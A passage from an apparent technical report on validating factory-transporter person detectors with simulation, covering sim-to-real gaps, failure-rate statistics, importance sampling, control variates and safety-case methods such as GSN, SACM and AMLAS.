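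Using simulation to choose between detectors may be easier than using it to predict single cases. *FailBench* (2026) compares models that watch a robot and judge whether it has completed its task. The models ranked almost identically in its real and simulated parts, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order. But their scores were closer together in simulation, so a developer relying on it would have underestimated how much the choice of model matters. The two parts contain different recordings, so comparing them cannot show whether a simulated failure recurs in the same real scene.

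Most of these results come from vehicles that follow a lane, so the percentages should not be applied to a factory. The mechanism probably does apply, at least in part, because the model cars drove indoors at up to about 1.4 metres a second, much like a transporter, and their cameras had to handle real light and unfamiliar backgrounds. Finding a worker among racks is a different and arguably harder task than following a white line, so there is little reason to expect simulated tests of it to be more reliable.

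Automated parking resembles factory transport more closely because it involves low speeds, a confined area and people on foot. Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, describe such a system from the car supplier DENSO. They trained and tested its pedestrian detector on images from the same simulator, so the results don't show whether performance in simulation predicts performance in the real world.

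### The TIGARS golf cart

TIGARS was a British and Japanese research project on the safety of self-driving road vehicles. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes its test vehicle, a golf cart that used the object detector YOLO, a stereo camera and a lidar (a laser distance sensor) to help set its speed. The team tested the cart on a virtual road called ViViD and in a laboratory, where the real cart ran on rollers in front of printed panels of people and cars.

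The lidar simulation ran too slowly at full fidelity to keep pace with the real system, so the team simulated only the 15 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The team argued that this did not affect its test cases, which is reasonable for a vehicle ahead on a road. A factory test in which a worker steps out from the side would need the omitted angles.

Even on a powerful computer, the simulation processed only about 57 seconds of data a minute, and the delay grew. If it grew evenly, it would reach about half a second after ten seconds. The timing also varied from run to run, so the tests were not repeatable. This undermines regression testing, because when developers rerun old tests after changing the software, a different result may come from the simulator and not from the change.

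Three problems appeared in the laboratory that had not occurred in ViViD. YOLO rarely recognised the printed car and often classified the whole panel as a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture. After a single brake command, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, so one false detection caused an unnecessary stop. The lidar, which was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, missed obstacles there or measured their distance badly.

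The "bed" may be an artefact of the laboratory, since real cars do not have a white border, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest printing a road behind the car next time. A physical test with unrealistic props can therefore also be a poor predictor. The braking fault and the blind spot, however, are problems with the cart itself. The virtual tests concentrated on the control algorithm, and the team attributes the difference in results to equipment that did not behave as it had assumed.

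One fault did appear in both environments. The distances from the camera software scattered widely, especially for close objects. Ryan, Fetcher and Imai conclude in *Using simulation* that a team has to justify its trust in both good and bad simulated results, and in every change it makes to the system to fit the simulation. Their example is a road vehicle, but slow sensor models and drifting clocks would cause the same problems in a simulated factory.

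### When simulators disagree

If real tests are expensive, a second simulator might serve as a check. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They built the same bare scene, a straight road with one person crossing from the right, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In each simulator, a search algorithm looked for scenarios in which the system missed a pedestrian in danger.

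The system failed in almost the same number of scenarios from each search, 229 of the 400 from PreScan (57.3 percent) and 236 of the 400 from Pro-SiVIC (59.0 percent). The researchers then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator. Of the 229 PreScan failures, 78 recurred in Pro-SiVIC (34.1 percent). Of the 236 Pro-SiVIC failures, 212 recurred in PreScan (89.8 percent).

Recognition explains only part of the disagreement between the two simulators. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, the system detected the pedestrian in 45. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian never came dangerously close, because the simulators moved them differently. Some disagreement is also expected when a search picks scenarios because they fail in one simulator, since some of them will only just fail there. The clearest finding common to both simulators was that the system always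 failed at 72 kilometres an hour or more, which is faster than any factory transporter travels.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a program that runs each scenario for a lane-keeping system in two simulators at once and steers the search towards failures that occur in both. On average, 70 percent of the failures it found held across simulators, compared with 47 percent for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, from *Two is Better Than One* (2023), searches in each simulator separately and merges the results. It reached 65 percent in the same comparison.

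A failure that appears in several simulators is more likely to be a real fault in the recognition software than one that appears in a single simulator, which may be a quirk of that simulator. But these studies checked failures against other simulators, which may all lack the same features of a real factory, such as reflective film or a crouching worker. Discarding failures that appear in only one simulator also suits debugging better than safety testing. If a detector misses a worker in only one of two simulators, it is sensible to stage that scene on the factory floor before ruling the failure out.

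The same test can also give different results when repeated in the same simulator. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator could pass on one run and fail on another. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a share of 1 to 5 percent in its own tests, depending on how failure is defined. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which uses a mobile robot as one of its two test cases, lists physics calculations, rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes.

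The 2022 study discarded its unstable tests. That is reasonable when building a clean dataset, but unwise when testing a safety function. A scene in which the robot stops on some runs and not on others is probably close to the limit of what the system can do, and similar scenes can still occur in the plant.

### The cost of the pairs

One objection to requiring a real test for every simulated one is that developers use simulation to avoid real tests. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* points out that real images may not exist before deployment.

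A modest sample of restaged scenes can calibrate a large number of simulated runs. Restaging the 53 BMW scenes took up to six hours, or just under seven minutes each. At that pace, 200 scenes would take about 23 hours. Scenes with a moving transporter would take longer, especially with repeats, but the work would still take only days or weeks. If the team then simulates 10,000 similar scenarios and 8,400 pass, the invented table suggests that about 300 of those passes would fail on the factory floor, though it can't be used to identify which ones.

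The sample can also be too small. To imitate the resources of a small company, *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) used 220 photographs of pallets in a warehouse and kept 20 ordinary and 20 difficult ones for testing. If one scenario in ten fails in reality, 20 pairs of simulated and real results would contain about two real failures, far too few to estimate the share that simulation reveals.

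Stocco and colleagues found a way to choose which simulated tests to repeat physically when the number of physical tests is limited. They ran each network many times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of its answers to measure uncertainty. Of the tests that passed in simulation, repeating only the more uncertain half on the real track would have caught 21 of the 25 failures that simulation missed, compared with about 12 for a random half. A team that selects tests this way still needs to repeat some chosen at random to estimate the failure rate among all simulated passes, because the rate among the most uncertain ones is different.

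The reply is convincing for ordinary scenes in an existing plant, but much weaker where simulation is most useful. Nobody will stage a worker collapsing under a moving load, so the team has to assume that a simulator that predicts real results well for a crouching volunteer also does so for a collapsing worker. If the plant is still being built, the pairs of real and simulated scenes have to come from a laboratory or a similar plant, where the light and clutter will differ.

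### When the calibration lapses

The paired results apply to one detector, one camera installation, one layout and one simulator. The detector usually changes first, often because of the test itself. Suppose the team in the invented example retrains its detector until all 200 scenarios pass in simulation. In the real factory, this fixes 10 of the 14 failures that simulation had revealed and none of the 6 it had missed, so real failures fall from 20 to 10. But the 10 scenarios that still fail in reality all pass in simulation. Simulation therefore no longer reveals any real failures, and the share of simulated passes that fail in reality has risen from 3.6 to 5 percent. Anyone who kept using the old figures would overrate both the detector and the simulator.

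A new camera sees the same worker with a different lens, exposure and noise. A new layout changes what hides him and where the light falls. A new renderer, or just an update, can alter shadows or timing without anyone touching the detector. How much the team has to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | Simulated runs | Runs on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| New detector | Repeat all | Replay recorded images; restage closed-loop runs |
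| New camera | Model the camera and repeat all | Restage all |
| New layout | Update the model and repeat the affected scenes | Restage the affected scenes |
| New renderer or simulator version | Repeat all | Keep the old results |

Every image from the floor tests is worth saving along with the measured positions, because a new detector can process the old recordings overnight. Closed-loop runs have to be repeated, though, because the new detector's decisions would have led to different images.

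Gradual changes, such as dimming lamps or darker new overalls, are harder to notice because nobody reports them. To check for them, the team can mark the positions of about twenty of its scenes on the floor and restage them every few months. Twenty pairs are too few to recalculate the table, but if the simulated and real results no longer agree in several pairs where they used to, the old figures no longer apply.

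## How much simulated runs prove statistically

Even with a well-calibrated simulator, running thousands of scenes without a failure only puts an upper bound on the detector's failure rate. It does not show that the rate is zero. A detector that fails on average once in 10,000 scenes has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without failing.

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

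```
    (1 − p)^n = 0.05
    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. After 20 such runs, it is about 14 percent. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a success rate of at least 83.2 percent, which is slightly more cautious because the paper uses a two-sided interval. The 95 percent confidence level describes the method, not the individual detector. If a team tested many detectors this way, the true failure rate would exceed the bound in at most one case in 20.

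*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives the general rule for tests with failures. With k failures in n runs, the bound is the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5 percent chance. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound from 0.1 percent to 0.16 percent. To bring it back to 0.1 percent, the team needs about 4,740 runs in total with no second failure.

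A simulated run is evidence about a type of failure only if that failure could have occurred in the run. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) uses the example of software that must not miss stop signs. The test set has 100,000 images, all with a stop sign, and the software passes if it misses fewer than 149. By the rule above, 148 misses give a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.17 percent on the miss rate. Adding images without stop signs would not lower this bound, just as images of empty aisles provide no evidence about missed workers.

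Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly and that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution. They concede that neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

### Frames, runs and workers

A test might consist of 50 runs of 200 frames each, with no misses. Counting all 10,000 frames as independent trials gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 0.03 percent on the miss rate. But hits and misses tend to persist from one frame to the next. If the detector finds a worker either in every frame of a run or in none, the test has only 50 independent trials, and the bound is 5.8 percent, almost 200 times as high.

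Survey statisticians have a rough correction for cases in between. With N frames in total, m frames per run and a correlation r between frames of the same run, the equivalent number of independent trials is:

```
    N / (1 + (m − 1) · r)
```

Even a correlation of 0.1 between frames reduces the 10,000 frames to the equivalent of about 480 independent trials. This correlation cannot be measured in a test without misses, because every frame has the same result, so the safe choice is to count each run as one trial.

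Runs can also have too much in common. If the simulator contains five human figures, 10,000 runs still sample only five people. If the detector recognises all five, and they are a random sample of the workforce, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of workers it cannot recognise is 45 percent. Real tests have the same problem, and *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation among the causes.

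Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's next move. They count each decision, rather than each camera image, as a trial, and warn that successive decisions may still depend on one another. To see how much this dependence matters, they use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few beliefs she can justify, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the software compatible with those beliefs and the test results.

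In this example, any doubt about whether the trials are independent makes confidence first rise with the number of failure-free trials and then fall, eventually towards zero. This happens because even an unreliable system can produce a very long series of successes if conditions stay easy, for example if a simulated transporter drives down the same well-lit aisle a million times.

### Real use and fresh scenes

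The test scenes also have to match real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires testers to follow the operational profile, meaning that each case is as likely in testing as in operation. If only 1 percent of 3,000 clean runs, or 30 scenes, have dim light, the upper bound on the failure rate in dim light is 9.5 percent. In a plant where one encounter in ten happens in dim light, the overall failure rate could therefore be about 1 percent, ten times the bound the team calculated from all 3,000 runs.

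Tuning the detector on the test scenes invalidates the bound on its failure rate. If a developer fixes every failure and reruns the same 3,000 scenes until all of them pass, the result shows that the fixes worked but does not bound the failure rate in new scenes.

Choosing the best of several detectors also makes a test without failures weaker evidence of reliability. If 20 candidates each fail in 0.1 percent of scenes, and each is tested on 3,000 scenes of its own, any one of them has a 5 percent chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one shows none is 64 percent. Vincent and colleagues show with a simulated robot hand that such a comparison needs a correction. A simple correction divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the 20 candidates, which raises the requirement to about 6,000 runs without a failure for each. Picking the winner first and then testing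 it on 3,000 new scenes takes fewer runs.

### Reweighting rare scenes

If a simulation presents situations as often as they occur in real use, testing the rare ones takes many scenes. In an earlier example, a detector missed half of all backlit, crouching workers, who appeared in one of every 10,000 encounters. A test with 1,000 random scenes would probably include none of these workers.

Importance sampling solves this by showing such scenes more often and then correcting for it. Each scene x receives a weight, which is its probability p(x) in the plant divided by its probability q(x) in the test:

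```
    w(x) = p(x) / q(x)
    estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failed runs) / n
```

Suppose half of 1,000 test runs show a backlit, crouching worker, a scene with a real frequency of 0.0001. Each of those runs then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of them fail, and 250 × 0.0002/1,000 gives the correct failure rate of one in 20,000. The typical error is 5 to 6 percent of that rate. Random sampling would need about 6.7 million runs to be as precise.

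But the 500 ordinary scenes each have a weight of almost 2, so a single failure among them would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.005 to 0.205 percent. Even if they all pass, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary scenes is 0.6 percent, twice what 1,000 random scenes without a failure would have given. Reweighting therefore measures a known weakness precisely but gives a looser bound on failures from unknown ones.

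The probabilities assumed for scenes in the plant also have to be right. If workers crouch against the light in one of every 2,000 encounters, rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the estimate is one-fifth of what it should be. The test must also be able to produce every scene that can occur in real use, a condition set out in *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (2017).

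Weighting test scenes to match real conditions becomes unstable when many factors vary at once, because the factors' weights multiply. If ten independent factors are each difficult in 10 percent of real encounters but in half of the test scenes, each difficult level has a weight of 0.2 and each easy level a weight of 1.8. A scene with ten easy levels then has a weight of about 357, while one with ten difficult levels has a weight of about one ten-millionth. A few scenes dominate the result, and 10,000 runs give only about as much precision as 71 equally weighted ones. A team can calculate this effective number of runs by dividing the square of the sum of its weights by the sum of their squares, and should report it with the result.

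Weights also multiply together over the course of a run. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) simulates a vehicle's perception errors moment by moment, and some runs end up with a weight of almost zero. Its algorithm evens out the weights while it learns which errors to simulate. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most such methods work only for short scenes with few moving objects. They would suit a transporter meeting one worker at a corner, but not a whole shift in a busy hall.

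### The limit set by paired tests

All these bounds apply to failures in simulation. A failure on the factory floor either also occurs in simulation or is a false pass. Therefore:

```
    P(fails on floor) ≤ P(fails in simulation)
                        + P(passes in simulation and fails on floor)
```

Vincent and colleagues derive a similar limit, in which the real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the size of the reality gap. More simulated runs tighten the bound on simulated failures, but tightening the bound on false passes requires paired tests. If 100 pairs contain no false pass, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the false-pass rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95 percent.

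| Clean simulated runs | Bound on simulated failures | Bound on false passes from 100 pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 2.95% | 3.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.95% | 2.98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.95% | 2.95% |

Even these sums are slightly too low. Each bound can be wrong one time in 20, so their sum holds with only 90 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence, the sum rises to about 3.7 percent.

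*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) applies the same mathematics to the difference between a robot's real and simulated behaviour. The largest difference among N random pairs of real and simulated runs is exceeded in at most a fraction ε of cases, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For 100 pairs and an ε of 3 percent, the confidence is again 95 percent.

If the detector passed all 100 scenarios on the floor, those real tests alone bound its failure rate at 2.95 percent. The million simulated runs may have helped the team find and fix faults beforehand, but they do not lower this bound. Lowering the bound on false passes to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 pairs without a false pass, or roughly 340 hours of staging at the pace of the BMW experiment.

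The inequality also wastes information, because it counts every false alarm in simulation as a possible real failure. In the invented example with 200 pairs, 32 scenarios failed in simulation (16 percent) and 6 were false passes (3 percent). These add up to 19 percent, but only 20 scenarios (10 percent) failed on the factory floor.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A better estimate starts from the real failure rate and uses simulation only to correct for luck in the choice of scenarios. Let Y be 1 if a scenario fails on the floor and 0 if it passes, and let S be the same for simulation. The team has n pairs and a much larger number of scenarios that it has only simulated. The estimate is:

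```
    estimate = mean of Y in the pairs
               + λ · (mean of S in the simulation-only runs − mean of S in the pairs)
```

If 1,800 of 10,000 simulation-only scenarios fail, the simulated failure rate is 18 percent, compared with 16 percent in the pairs. The pairs were probably a little too easy, so the estimate of the real failure rate should be higher than 10 percent. The estimate rises to 12 percent with a weight λ of 1 and to 10.8 percent with a weight of 0.4.

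The basic form of prediction-powered inference uses a weight of 1. The control variates method chooses the weight that makes the estimate vary least from sample to sample. Engineers had already used control variates to speed up purely simulated tests of automated vehicles, for example in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022).

The best weight follows from the 200 pairs, of which 14 failed in both places, 6 only on the floor and 18 only in simulation:

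```
    Var(Y)    = 0.10 × 0.90            = 0.090
    Var(S)    = 0.16 × 0.84            = 0.134
    Cov(Y, S) = 14/200 − 0.10 × 0.16   = 0.054

    Var(Y − λS) = 0.090 − 2λ × 0.054 + λ² × 0.134
    best λ      = 0.054 / 0.134        = 0.40
```

| Weight λ | Variance per pair | 200 real tests do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (simulation ignored) | 0.090 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 155 |
| 0.40 | 0.068 | 264 |

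Giving the simulated results full weight (a weight of 1) is worse than ignoring them, because the 18 false alarms add variation unrelated to the real result. With only 2 false alarms, the same weight would lower the variance to 0.040, and 200 tests would give an estimate as precise as about 455 tests without simulation. False alarms therefore make a simulator much less useful for estimating a failure rate.

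The table assumes unlimited simulated runs, but 10,000 give nearly the same result, 262 instead of 264. The benefit depends mainly on the correlation between Y and S, which is 0.49 here. Its square, 0.24, is the largest possible fractional reduction in variance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb for planning a study: predictions that explain half of the variation halve the number of real samples needed. It also warns that the rule is unreliable with fewer than 20 real samples, and it leaves clustered data, such as frames from the same run, to future work.

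### Savings in robotics and driving

Two studies show how much the saving depends on this correlation. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used control variates for cars and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used prediction-powered inference for a robot arm that picks up and places household objects.

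| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, cars at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Luo and colleagues, four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |
| Badithela and colleagues, arm trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues, general-purpose arm software, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues, same software, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |

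In the driving test, adding simulated runs made 138 real samples as informative as 807. But the simulator had reconstructed the same drives that were recorded, so a close match between simulated and real results is not surprising. The researchers also measured the distance to the nearest vehicle, which is easier to estimate than the rate of a rare failure.

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6 percent. They equate the improvement to 38 percent more real tests, but a drop that size corresponds to only about 6 percent more.

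The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to a safety function. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position, the arm did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. There is equally little for a simulator to predict when a detector almost never fails. More simulated runs could not make up for a weak match either. In a check with up to 50,000 runs, the interval barely shrank after 5,000.

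*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried the method with only 20 pairs at a time, plus 1,000 simulated runs in a scene built by Gaussian splatting. The team repeated the 20 pairs three times for each of two robot control models. The spread of the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for one model and from 5.8 to 2.9 for the other. These results are promising, but three repeats are too few to measure a spread reliably.

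*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, reports a larger saving in trials from grading results instead of recording only success or failure. In one comparison, graded scores established a difference in 18 trials that took 80 with success-or-failure results. A factory team could record how far the transporter stopped from the worker. The review also estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs, so a team with 60 cannot be sure how much it saves by using simulation.

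Rare failures are a more serious problem. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of rare events, the intervals of one such method contained the true value far less often than they should have. Badithela and colleagues also warn that intervals from control variates can be too narrow in small samples. For instance, if all 200 floor tests pass, Y is always 0 and its measured variance is also 0. The usual formula then gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, although the upper bound on the failure rate after 200 clean tests is 1.5 percent.

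The methods are better suited to recall (also called the true positive rate), where misses are more common. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends them to recall, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as intended.

### The distance to a safety function

A function that stops a machine for a person is typically required to have less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Such limits mainly concern equipment breakdowns, so they do not translate directly into a permitted rate of recognition errors, but they indicate the order of magnitude. If a transporter meets ten people an hour, one failure in a million hours is one in ten million encounters.

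After 3,000 runs without a failure in a perfect simulator, the detector could still fail as often as once in 1,000 encounters, or once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the required rate. After 100 failure-free tests on the factory floor, it could still fail every three to four hours. Demonstrating the required rate by testing alone would take about 30 million failure-free encounters, which would take almost 400 years to stage at the pace of the BMW experiment.

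Exposing an unsafe system takes much less testing than showing that a system is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track, and estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). That is roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers, and a few thousand miles are enough to detect a rate that high. Showing that the software was as safe as a human driver would take about a million miles without a crash.

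Earlier evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor is already 90 percent confident, before any testing, that the error rate is below about one in nine billion. By their formula, she would then need about 7.5 million clean encounters instead of 30 million to be 95 percent confident of a rate below one in ten million. However, a single failure would remove much of this confidence, and in the most sceptical version of their analysis, no number of later successes restores it. The initial 90 percent also has to come from evidence outside the test, such as the system's design, its development history or the record of similar products.

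## Simulation evidence in an assurance argument

Tests alone cannot show that a detector is safe enough, so engineers combine the results with other evidence in an assurance case. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. Assurance cases about safety are usually called safety cases, and the nuclear, rail and aviation industries have long used them to satisfy regulators.

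### Claims, evidence and the links between them

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the ceiling camera detects people in time for the transporter to stop". The context specifies what the claim covers, for example which hall and which camera. An assumption is a statement the team accepts without proof, such as "nobody runs in the hall". A strategy explains how smaller claims together support a larger one, perhaps by treating each aisle separately. Evidence, such as a test log, supports the lowest-level claims.

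Putting a statement in the wrong category can hide a doubt. If the team lists "nobody runs in the hall" as context, it reads like a description of the building, and a reviewer may not question it. SCSC lists the misuse of context as a common error.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York, presents an assurance argument as a diagram. Witulski (2016), in slides on spacecraft electronics, defines a goal as a claim and a solution as a piece of evidence. Rectangles represent claims, parallelograms represent strategies and circles represent evidence. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it.

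The 2021 version of GSN added two features that matter for simulated tests. An assurance claim point marks an arrow in the diagram so that the team can attach a separate argument for trusting that link. The dialectic extension lets a reviewer add a counterclaim or counter-evidence and mark whatever it defeats. *Dialectic Extension*, a documentation page for GSN software, shows that a user can mark a whole element as defeated or only its relation to another element.

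### What SACM adds

The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2019) is a data format for assurance cases from the Object Management Group, a consortium that writes software standards. Wei, Kelly and colleagues explain in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) that developers of GSN software had each defined their own format, which made it hard to move cases between programs.

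SACM also has a controlled vocabulary, whose shared definitions expose differences in how a word is used. In a safety requirement, for example, "person" presumably includes someone lying under a conveyor, while in a set of training images it may mean only people who are standing. SACM can also link each claim to the exact file that supports it. If a simulated result is linked to the version of the renderer that produced it, software could find every claim that needs review after a renderer update.

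Each claim in SACM has a declared state, which is "asserted" by default. A claim can also be assumed, axiomatic (true without further argument), defeated or in need of support, or it can take its state from a claim it cites. The links between claims are assertions too, so they can have the same states. A link can also be marked as a counter-argument.

A reviewer can therefore refute the link between evidence and a claim without disputing the evidence. "The detector passed 3,000 simulated approaches" may remain true even if someone has refuted the inference from simulation to the real plant. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2019 that GSN had no specific way to express counter-arguments. Its dialectic extension has since added one, so SACM's main remaining advantages are its vocabulary and its links to files.

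### The six stages of AMLAS

GSN and SACM are notations for writing an argument, but they do not determine which claims a learned detector needs. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, supplies argument patterns for identifying those claims. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the assurance work into six stages.

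| Stage | What the team produces | Where simulation can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector's role, operating domain and share of the safety requirements | Not directly |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | Simulating a system that just meets the targets, to see whether it is safe |
| 3. Data | Separate images for development, internal tests and verification | Making images, then checking the gap between them and the real environment |
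| 4. Learning | Candidate models and a reasoned choice among them | Training and internal tests on the images from stage 3 |
| 5. Verification | Results on images that the developers have not used | Making test images of rare or difficult situations |
| 6. Deployment | The model on its final hardware, with monitoring | Feeding simulated images to the final hardware |

The paper's worked example is a road vehicle that must recognise stop signs. One safety requirement is that the detector finds a sign in 95 percent of frames taken within 80 metres of it. In stage 2, the researchers convert this and two other requirements into a single target, an mAP of at least 0.90.

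After this conversion, a detector can meet the target but fail the safety requirement. One that finds 90 percent of the signs and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90, so it meets the target but misses twice as many signs as the requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues ask the team to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all the original requirements, and here that check would reveal that the threshold is too low.

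In stage 3, the team checks its images for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In the example, too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. These make the set more complete but may be less relevant, because the detector may not respond to synthetic rain as it does to real rain. Counting images cannot show whether it does, so the team also checks the gap between the collected images and the place where the system will work.

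Stage 5 has a similar difficulty. In the paper's illustrative curve, the detector's mAP falls as software adds fog to the test images, and drops below the target at a fog level of 0.5. The curve is useful only if someone has worked out how thick real fog is at that level.

### An argument for a ceiling camera

Suppose transporters cross a hall where workers walk between racks. A ceiling camera can see a worker before a transporter's own laser scanner can. When the camera's detector reports a person near a transporter, the control system sends that transporter a stop command.

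The detection distance follows from the stopping distance. An earlier example used a transporter that travels at 1.5 metres a second and needs 0.3 seconds to gather three frames, 0.2 seconds to process them and 1.5 seconds to brake. With a ceiling camera, the stop command also has to travel over the wireless network, which might take 0.1 seconds. If a worker walks towards the transporter at 1.6 metres a second, the two cover:

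```
    transporter:  1.5 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) + 1.125   = 2.025 m
    worker:       1.6 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.5)     = 3.360 m
    total                                           = 5.385 m
```

With a small margin, the requirement could be that in at least 99.9 percent of approaches, the detector makes the first of three successive detections while the worker is still 5.5 metres away. One late detection in 1,000 would be far too many if the camera were the only protection, so the team has to state the assumption that the laser scanner works independently of the camera and would stop the transporter in most of the remaining cases.

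The claim that the detector meets its safety requirement in this hall depends on six premises. The numbers on the right label the matching claims in the AMLAS diagrams.

| Premise | Claim in AMLAS |
|---|---|
| 1. The detection requirement captures the hazard | G2.3 |
| 2. Verification was independent of development | G5.2 |
| 3. The test data suffice for the intent of the requirement | G5.9 |
| 4. The test platform represents the operating one | G5.6 |
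| 5. The detector passed the tests | G5.3 |
| 6. The result survives integration and use | G6.2 to G6.4 |

Premises 2 to 5 come from the AMLAS verification pattern. The pattern also has a branch for formal verification, which proves mathematically that, for example, small changes to an image do not change the detector's output. Paterson and colleagues note that such proofs do not yet scale to many networks used in industry, so a factory team will probably have to rely on tests.

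The first premise is that the requirement captures the hazard. A simulator can help check this before a detector exists. A simple program takes the detector's place, reading the workers' true positions and reporting each worker when they are exactly 5.5 metres away. If a transporter still hits someone, the requirement is too weak.

But the simulation is based on the same hazard analysis as the requirement, so both may omit the same danger. If a worker runs at 3 metres a second, for example, the necessary distance rises to 8.3 metres, which a simulator in which everybody walks would never show. The best remedy is to look for such behaviour in incident records and on the factory floor, and to list "nobody runs" as an assumption that reviewers can dispute. Even then, some hazards appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed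 a hazard its designers had not identified. The system could give the right diagnosis without marking all the relevant tissue.

**Premise 2 is that verification was independent of development.** With simulation, a separate team can easily generate new test scenes after the developers have finished and keep the scenes secret from them.

However, new scenes are not necessarily independent. If both teams use the same renderer and the same twelve virtual workers, the detector may have learned features of those twelve figures that real people lack. The verification team should therefore use different figures and textures, and preferably a different renderer. It also has to replace its scenes after every failed attempt, because AMLAS is iterative and the developers receive the verification results. After a few rounds, they would otherwise know a good deal about a test that is meant to be secret.

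The third premise is that the test data suffice for the intent of the requirement. Simulation helps most here, because it can show a worker lying in an aisle or crouching with the light behind them without endangering anyone. A team can also make a condition gradually worse until the detector fails, as in the fog example.

Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be challenging, and accept that difficult cases will be overrepresented. Such a set cannot support the 99.9 percent figure, so the team needs a second set in which situations occur about as often as they do in the factory hall.

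The harder problem is listing every situation that could occur. The stop-sign example lists six factors with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, and none of them includes falling snow. In a factory, the team can compare its list with a random sample of images from the plant's cameras. If 1,000 independent images contain nothing that the simulator lacks, unlisted content probably appears in less than 0.3 percent of images. This check is strong evidence that the list covers ordinary clutter, but it could easily miss a rare event such as a burst pipe.

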